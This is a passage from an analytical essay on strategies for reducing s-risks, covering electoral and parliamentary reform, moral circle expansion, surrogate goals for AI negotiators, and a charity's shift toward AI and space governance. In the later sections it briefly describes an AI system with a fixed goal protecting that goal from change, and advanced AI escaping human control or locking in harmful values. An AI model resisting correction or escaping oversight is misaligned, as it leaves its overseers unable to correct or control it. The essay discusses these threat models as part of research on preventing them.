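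Electoral reform shows how hard it is to find a change that is both achievable and clearly good. The best-known proposal among effective altruists is approval voting, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like. Baumann has argued that it might be better to back systems with a track record in competitive elections. People disagree widely about which method is best, and Baumann complains that they tend to pick a favourite and collect one-sided arguments for it. Parties in power often benefit from the existing rules and block changes to them. Britain has debated voting reform for centuries and still elects the House of Commons by first-past-the-post. Baumann concluded that political reform is a top priority only if someone can identify proposals that are tractable and robustly positive.

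### Parliaments and presidents

According to Rozas, *Avoiding the Worst* offers a more specific idea, which is to gradually replace presidential systems with parliamentary ones to make conflict and instability less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering's 2026 essay *Reducing Suffering: An Institutional Approach* also recommends a move towards parliamentarism. In a presidential system, voters elect the head of government separately from the legislature and for a fixed term, while in a parliamentary system the government depends on the legislature, which can dismiss it.

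The political scientist Juan Linz made the best-known argument for parliamentary over presidential systems. He argued that a president and a legislature can reach deadlock, that a fixed term is rigid, and that an office only one side can win makes politics "a zero-sum game" (quoted in Neilson, 2025, *Global, national and societal initiatives directed at reversing democracy's current tribulations*). Neilson also gives the case for presidential systems: direct election is arguably more democratic, and two independent branches may keep government more limited.

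Comparisons between countries give some support to parliamentary government. John Gerring and colleagues examined 14 outcomes, including income, corruption, illiteracy and the quality of the bureaucracy. They found a statistically distinguishable advantage for parliamentary government on seven and a disadvantage on none. But these outcomes measure good government rather than war or atrocity. Countries also don't adopt their constitutions at random. Presidential systems are common in Latin America, which has a long history of military coups, while parliamentary systems are common in rich Western Europe. Statistical methods can only partly separate the effect of a constitution from that of a country's history.

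Blondel and Thiebault (2020) argue that presidential and parliamentary systems both depend mainly on strong parties with a lively liberal-democratic character, and that both are likely to face crises when such parties decline. Carroll and Bäck (2026), in *Polarisation as a challenge to parliamentary governance*, accept that parliaments have ways to resolve policy disagreements, but argue that hostility between political identities makes it hard to form governments and keep them stable even where a policy compromise is available. Baumann fears this tribal kind of polarisation. Ganghof, in *How forms of government shape models of democracy*, argues that separating powers between branches can make a democracy more resilient, but that concentrating executive power in one directly elected president increases the risks. If Ganghof is right, reformers might do better to keep the separation of powers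 but give up the single president.

Hungary casts doubt on the idea that parliaments prevent authoritarian rule. A commentary in New Eastern Europe (2026) praises the stability of parliamentary democracy in Germany and the Nordic countries but describes the Hungarian system as under severe strain since Viktor Orbán's party took power in 2010. A legislature can remove a dangerous prime minister, but a loyal majority can also help one weaken every other check on power. Parliamentary government still looks like a sensible default for a country writing a new constitution. The evidence does not show that switching would make an established presidential democracy safer, and the change could itself cause the instability that Baumann wants to avoid.

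### Representing those who cannot vote

Future people cannot vote under any political system. *Representing future generations in the political process* (Baumann, 2020) cites an overview of 33 institutions and policies that might take account of their interests, such as a ministry for future generations, a constitutional commitment or extra voting weight for the young. Baumann is sceptical of unequal votes, which could be misused, and there is no good evidence that younger voters support long-term policies more than older ones do. Official commitments can also be weak in practice. Germany made animal protection a constitutional goal in 2002, but he reports that this has not led to significant change.

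Anyone can claim that their programme serves future people, who cannot yet contradict them. Baumann is therefore most enthusiastic about a proposal from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for getting more objective information. Regular surveys would ask people whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes. Traders would bet on the results of future surveys about today's policies, and opponents of a policy could cite the odds. A bolder version would give every citizen shares that pay out in a century, with a larger payout the more people at that time approve of what their predecessors did. If citizens could sell their shares earlier, they would have a financial reason to care about that approval now.

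But propaganda can also produce approval. Baumann imagines a world divided between a Red and a Blue ideology, either of which could permanently defeat the other, and the winner's successors will approve whichever side wins. He suggests also measuring people's well-being and how freely they form their judgments. He raises a further problem for anyone worried about s-risks. If future people care no more about animals or artificial minds than people do now, giving them more resources could increase suffering. He still expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

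### Separating values from facts

Better institutions will not help much if people argue badly about how to use them. *Reasoned Politics* (Vinding, 2022) proposes a two-step ideal. The first, normative step is to state and argue for one's values, such as reducing suffering, maximising happiness minus suffering, or protecting certain rights. The second, empirical step is to ask which policies would best realise those values, given the evidence. People should be willing to change their minds at both steps.

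Two people may oppose a ban on cages for hens for different reasons. One may think that the suffering of hens does not matter, while the other cares about hens but expects farmers abroad to produce the eggs instead. Trade figures could change the second person's mind, but the first needs a moral argument. Political debates often mix up moral and factual disagreements like these, so nobody addresses the one that divides the speakers.

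Vinding asks politicians only to set out their moral philosophy somewhere, not to explain it in every debate. He doubts that telling individuals about their biases will do much, and hopes instead that communities which already reward open-mindedness will develop better norms that slowly spread. He answers the objection that this is unrealistic by saying that universal literacy and democracy once seemed even more far-fetched. *Five recommendations for better political discourse*, an essay from the same year, has a similar aim. Baumann observes in his overview that society already treats violence against political opponents as illegitimate, but has no equally strong norm of being charitable to them or of doing research before making factual claims.

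The two steps do not favour any particular values, but Vinding argues that reducing suffering should be a central aim of politics. He ends the book with a manifesto for an imaginary party, the Alliance of Reason and Compassion, though a reader could follow his method and arrive at a very different one. The method is also vulnerable to the motivated reasoning Vinding describes, because people who already want a policy can choose their factual beliefs to suit it and still present the two steps separately.

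### Institutions and allies

In *Reducing Suffering: An Institutional Approach*, the Center for Reducing Suffering combines many of these proposals with others, including citizens' assemblies, pilot programmes and planning for worst-case scenarios. The Center argues that institutions outlast the people who reform them, and that better ones should be useful whatever technologies emerge. Because bad rules also last, its proposals include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

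The Center credits democracies with better protection of civil liberties, less political violence and generally higher animal-welfare standards, and attributes this to their responsiveness. Citizens who suffer harm can vote, protest or go to court. But many of the most likely victims of an s-risk, such as animals and artificial minds, can do none of these things, and democracies have factory farms too. Baumann conceded in 2020 that a more effective government might still act badly from a suffering-focused perspective if most people do not care about all sentient beings. He saw this as a possible reason to work on values through moral advocacy rather than on political efficiency.

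The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan*, also from 2026, advises campaigners to cooperate across party lines and avoid sweeping narratives about, say, the evils of capitalism or moral decay. It does not ask them to be centrists or to avoid strong positions. It argues that if the public comes to see reducing suffering as the project of one political tribe, the other tribe will resist it, potential allies will leave, and the conflict will add to polarisation, which is itself a risk factor. Animal welfare and climate change may already have become partisan in this way.

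This is sensible advice for a small charity, but it is hard to follow while proposing constitutional change. Proportional representation would take seats from some parties and give them to others, and the losers are unlikely to see its advocates as neutral. In *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum agrees that most of the community should stay largely nonpartisan, but wants more movements to be bipartisan, with committed advocates and funders in both parties. A reform would then have defenders whichever party was in power, but those defenders would have to keep cooperating while working for rival parties.

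To attract allies, Ajantaival recommends that campaigners work towards positive proxies, which are conditions that people with different values already want and that should also make s-risks less likely. Most people prefer goals that are concrete, constructive and measurable, but preventing s-risks is abstract and endless, and success may produce no visible result. Examples of positive proxies include greater cooperation and safeguards against malevolent leaders. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction, or about people alive today, could support either without putting s-risks first.

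Ajantaival warns against pursuing a proxy so hard that one loses sight of the real aim. A government could sign many more treaties, for instance, without becoming any less likely to go to war. Baumann argues for working on s-risks partly because few people do, and the same reasoning suggests a drawback of shared goals. The more widely people share a goal, the more of them are probably already pursuing it, and the less difference one small charity can make by joining in.

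## Should the effort go into widening moral concern or into AI and space governance?

People who want to prevent s-risks can work broadly or narrowly. Broad work means improving the values or institutions of future decision-makers without predicting which decisions they will face. Examples include political reform and moral circle expansion, which means extending moral concern to more kinds of sentient beings. Narrow work concerns a particular technology, for example by building a safeguard into an AI system or negotiating a treaty on settling other planets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that broad work may improve a wider range of possible futures, but it also changes many things at once, and some of those changes could backfire.

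Baumann has long been unsure which is better. In 2026 his charity began to move towards AI and space.

### The case for widening moral concern

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020), Baumann points out that nonhuman beings far outnumber humans, but humans hold all the political power. He concludes that the future can go well for everyone only if those in power care enough about beings unlike themselves. He calls the values of powerful people arguably the most fundamental determinant of the future, because values determine how people use their technology. According to Rozas, he makes a similar case in the book and gives moral advocacy more attention than political institutions.

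The argument for widening moral concern works best for incidental s-risks. A company whose managers and customers cared about artificial minds would not knowingly run a profitable process that tortured them. The argument is weaker for agential s-risks, since a sadistic dictator already knows that the victims suffer. Wider concern could even give extortionists more leverage, because a threat to torment beings only works against a government that cares about them.

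Baumann's 2017 essay *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggested that even fairly little moral concern might be enough to prevent much suffering. Most people care little about farmed animals, yet many societies have basic welfare laws and require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. He thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If so, a small minority might secure the easiest safeguards without persuading everyone else to share its concern.

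Whether mild concern is enough to prevent suffering depends on the price of preventing it. If a painless way of running some computation cost 1% more than a painful one, a mildly concerned society might well pay. If it cost 50% more, the society probably would not. Baumann hopes that technology will keep such prices low, but adds that the concern must cover all sentient beings. Most people love dogs and cats, but that compassion, however strong, does not help pigs. By 2020 he was calling it "possible but far from clear" that a low degree of concern would be enough.

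Another attraction of advocacy is that it requires no detailed forecast. Someone who works on AI has to assume that AI will be pivotal, and often has to guess how it will develop. Baumann says an advocate has to assume instead that campaigning wins more support than opposition, that people with better values act better, and that human values will still influence the future. As a possible counterexample to the second assumption, he notes that many animal rights advocates want to preserve wilderness, where animals suffer. The third would be false if uncontrolled AI or ruthless competition decided what happened. But advocacy could help even if public opinion later reverted, because some of the people it had persuaded might have done useful work on AI in the meantime.

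A campaign to widen moral concern would differ from most animal advocacy. In his 2020 essay, Baumann argues that whether a welfare reform comes in 2025 or 2030 matters less than whether the movement stays healthy and eventually achieves lasting concern. He prefers campaigns against speciesism to campaigns for veganism because veganism is mainly about farmed animals, and he wants the movement to include wild animals, invertebrates and possibly artificial minds.

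### How advocacy could fail

The effects of widening moral concern may fade. Baumann notes that values, like ecosystems, may return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, and that people once campaigned for many causes that nobody now remembers. In reply, he cites the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism. These examples show that large changes can last, but not how often campaigns succeed, because only the successes are widely remembered. It is also hard to tell what caused such changes. Slavery may have ended because of abolitionists or because industrialisation made it less useful. Baumann thinks that values and technology probably influence each other.

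Advocacy can also provoke opposition. Baumann mentions the American Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaign against gay people may have produced more activists on the other side. In 2017 he doubted that compassion for animals would cause a similar reaction, because people who disagreed with it did not organise against it. In 2020 he warned that a backlash could be serious and permanent if animal advocacy became too divisive.

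According to Rozas, Baumann warns in the book that moral circle expansion could encourage conflict or lead future decision-makers to adopt the wrong values. Rozas finds this controversial because such scenarios seem significantly less plausible than those in which wider concern does a great deal of good. That is reasonable for ordinary backlash, which may only delay a reform, but the size of the harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 2% chance of causing 100. Backfire is ten times less likely than success, but the expected benefit and expected harm are both 2 units, so they cancel out. Anyone who worries about s-risks because unlikely disasters can be enormous has to apply the same reasoning to their own campaigns.

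Max Daniel has argued that values spreading is crowded, because religious, political and philosophical groups all compete for people's attention. Paul Christiano has argued that it is often zero-sum, because each group's campaign leads others to campaign for something else. Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and that nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. This is a good answer to Christiano for a cause like animal welfare. It is less convincing for suffering-focused ethics, because people who want a large and happy future population may see those ethics as a threat to what they value most.

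### Does concern for animals extend to artificial minds?

If most future victims are artificial, a campaign for animals will help them only if people's concern for animals carries over to artificial beings. Baumann wrote in a footnote to his 2020 essay that it was unclear whether this happens. He added that it might be better to campaign for artificial beings directly if they will eventually be the most numerous. He tentatively proposed promoting concern for all sentient beings and adjusting the message as people learned more about artificial sentience.

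*Moral circle expansion* (2021) is more optimistic. It presents evidence, at both small and large scales of society, that greater concern for some outlying groups makes concern for others easier. This supports Baumann's strategy in general, but whether concern for animals leads to concern for machines needs a separate test. If a survey found that people who care about animals also care about artificial minds, the reason might be that compassionate people care about both. To learn whether a campaign for hens changes attitudes to machines, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a group and later ask everyone about artificial minds.

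Advocates for artificial minds also face doubt about whether those minds can suffer at all. Most people already believe that a hen can feel pain, so an advocate has to persuade them only that the pain matters. With an AI system, someone can agree that all suffering matters and still deny that the system suffers, and nobody has a reliable way to find out. People could also make the opposite error and give moral weight to systems that feel nothing, and they might then spend resources on them that could have helped beings who do suffer.

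In a spring 2026 post on basic rights for AIs, the Center for Reducing Suffering noted that many people may accept some concern for AI welfare but think that rights for current or near-future systems go too far. An advocate could therefore persuade people that AI welfare matters without winning their support for the policies that would protect artificial minds.

### Working on the technology itself

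Baumann's chapter on emerging technologies starts from the view that halting technological progress is unrealistic. According to Rozas, Baumann concludes that people should try to keep technology from outpacing their ethical concern, and sees AI safety as one of the best ways to deal with the problem. He also wants to prevent new technologies from causing political instability, which could lead to arms races or help malevolent people acquire the technologies.

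Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that aligning AI systems with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. An aligned system could cause an s-risk by obeying a cruel owner, while a misaligned system might kill everyone without causing one. Some researchers therefore look for measures aimed specifically at the worst outcomes.

Surrogate goals, which Baumann called promising in 2017, are one such measure. Developers give an AI system a harmless extra goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead of what really matters. Suppose an AI system negotiates for a city, and a hostile AI threatens to create a million suffering minds unless the city hands over some of its resources. Before any dispute arises, the city's engineers could make their system consider it exactly as bad for someone to build a particular useless tower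 in the desert as to create those minds. The hostile AI can then threaten to build the tower. If negotiations fail and it carries out the threat, it builds the tower instead of creating suffering minds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hostile AI carries out one threat in 20 and creates 1,000 units of suffering each time. The expected suffering is 50 units per threat, which falls to zero if every threat shifts to the tower. The hostile AI loses nothing by switching, because the city gives in as often as before and pays as much.

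The method works only under demanding conditions. The hostile AI must know about the extra goal and believe that it is real, and the threat to build the tower must be about as easy to carry out and as credible as the original one. If the city's system gave in more readily over the tower, it would attract more threats, but if it gave in less readily, the hostile AI would go back to threatening the minds. Surrogate goals can also help only with threats, so they would not stop a sadist, who wants the suffering itself, or a company that causes suffering as a by-product.

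The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on a broader class of such measures called safe Pareto improvements. These change how the parties, or AI systems acting for them, handle a dispute, and must leave each party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the dispute would have gone. On the page *Work with us*, CLR calls them "our main line of work on conflict between AI systems". In its plans for 2026, CLR aimed to turn its proposals into concrete requests to AI companies and to hire one to three researchers for experiments on AI personas, the characters that AI models take on, and how to steer them.

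CLR staff give two reasons for choosing AI. First, people alive today may be able to shape the first very powerful systems. Second, an AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, since a later version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve it. A bad goal in the first dominant system could therefore last for a very long time, and preventing it would not require foreseeing the following centuries. This addresses cluelessness better than most broad work can, but it depends on AI developing roughly as CLR expects and on a few companies agreeing to the requests.

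### The Center's turn towards AI

In its strategic plan, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes itself as "agnostic" about how best to influence transformative AI because it does not know whether, when or in what form such systems will emerge. It avoids concentrating on particular scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI system, and cites psychological research suggesting that people settle on one focus too early. In the 2021 podcast episode *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion*, Baumann similarly said there was at least some chance that AI would be a crucial technology, and that if so, shaping it well would be very important.

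In *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* (April 2026), the Center for Reducing Suffering reviews the arguments. The main argument for focusing on AI is that advanced AI could lock in harmful values, either because some people use it to entrench their power or because humans lose control of it. Even without lock-in, it could lead to terrible conflicts, more factory farming or suffering artificial minds. The Center also cites work by METR, which evaluates AI models, suggesting that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially.

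The arguments against focusing on AI are more varied. Current methods might not lead to human-level AI, and even a transformative technology may spread slowly, as electricity did. Companies and governments have such strong reasons to develop AI that a few altruists may not influence its development, and many other people already work on it. It is also unclear what to do, since better technical alignment could make misuse easier. The doubts about capability are weaker than they were in April, because AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this progress has not clarified which policies would reduce suffering.

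The Center for Reducing Suffering proposed a middle course of taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else. It favoured building a community around suffering-focused AI governance and researching neglected subjects such as artificial suffering, cooperative AI and worst-case AI safety. It also wanted to be ready to act more directly if necessary.

*The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, which the charity published in July, describes a field of research on how institutions, policies and norms for AI can reduce suffering as effectively as possible. Researchers would also examine proposals made for other reasons, such as preventing cyberattacks or bioweapons, to see whether they reduce suffering too and how to modify them. For example, a rule requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities might also require them to look for signs of distress. The charity's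 stated reason is that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI governance and may remain neglected. That answers the objection that AI is a crowded field, but it does not show that a small group can change policy.

The two efforts overlap. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper announced the same month, warns that technically aligning AI with today's flawed values could preserve our moral blind spots and even lock them in. In that case, governance that keeps AI under human control would not be enough, because those humans might not care about the victims. Alistair Stewart had argued in a February guest post for the Center for Reducing Suffering that AI governance can help protect animals, but that people must also decide what goals they want AI systems to have.

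In 2017, Baumann suggested combining the two approaches by influencing the values of the people who shape technology. A critic commenting on the forum post *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* summarised the reasoning as being that if the people who create AI have a wider circle of moral concern, the civilisation that follows is less likely to contain vast suffering. The critic was not persuaded. Engineers who care about animals may still build what their employers and customers want, and a system that escapes human control may not act in line with its makers' values. However, AI developers are a much smaller audience than society as a whole, and an advocate could reach them sooner.

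Baumann noted in 2020 that widening moral concern is urgent only if a lock-in or another pivotal event may come soon, since later generations could otherwise do it. But if the event comes very soon, slow public campaigns will be too late. If a campaign needs 40 years and there is a 50% chance that AI fixes the dominant values before then, the campaign loses about half its expected value, and work that can succeed within a few years becomes relatively more attractive. This is a good reason for a charity to move some, but not all, of its effort towards AI.

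By late 2026 the charity had moved further toward AI and space governance than its spring essay suggested. Its older list of research questions covered moral philosophy, the general strategic situation and possible interventions. The Center for Reducing Suffering now says in *Open Questions on AI and Space* that it expects these two areas to be especially important in its near-term work. It is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers, who would identify and develop AI or space governance interventions for reducing s-risks. It also plans to start a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027.

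This is compatible with the strategic plan, because someone who does not know how to influence AI has a reason to pay a researcher to find out. But the charity now puts its staff at about three full-time equivalents, so one or two full-time hires would be a quarter to two fifths of the enlarged team. If they found nothing useful, the charity would have given up a lot of other work.

### Space and alien civilisations

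Space governance raises the more basic question of whether human expansion into space would increase suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thought expansion more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. But because many other people care a great deal about expansion, he proposed letting them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than trying to prevent it.

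In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021), Vinding and Baumann argue that discussions of s-risks usually consider only how much suffering human civilisation might cause. If alien civilisations may also cause s-risks, humanity's effect has two tails, because humans might greatly increase total suffering or greatly reduce it. They could increase it by bringing suffering to otherwise empty places, or reduce it by settling a region before a crueller civilisation does or by persuading that civilisation to behave better.

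Suppose humans would create 10 units of suffering if they settled some distant region. If they stay away, there is a 20% chance that aliens settle it and create 100 units, so the expected suffering is 20 units. Human settlement then reduces expected suffering by 10 units. If the chance of alien settlement is only 5%, the expected suffering without humans is 5 units, and human settlement increases it by 5. Nobody knows the real figures. A meeting between two civilisations could also start a war worse than anything either would have done alone.

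The argument therefore gives no reason to hurry into space, but it weakens the case for keeping humans on Earth. It also makes the settlers' values more important, since humans indifferent to other beings would be unlikely to improve on the aliens. The Center for Reducing Suffering has launched an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering to learn more about what space governance could contribute. Some rules look useful whether or not aliens exist. For instance, a ban on seeding lifeless planets with wild animals would prevent one source of suffering without anyone having to decide whether humanity should expand.
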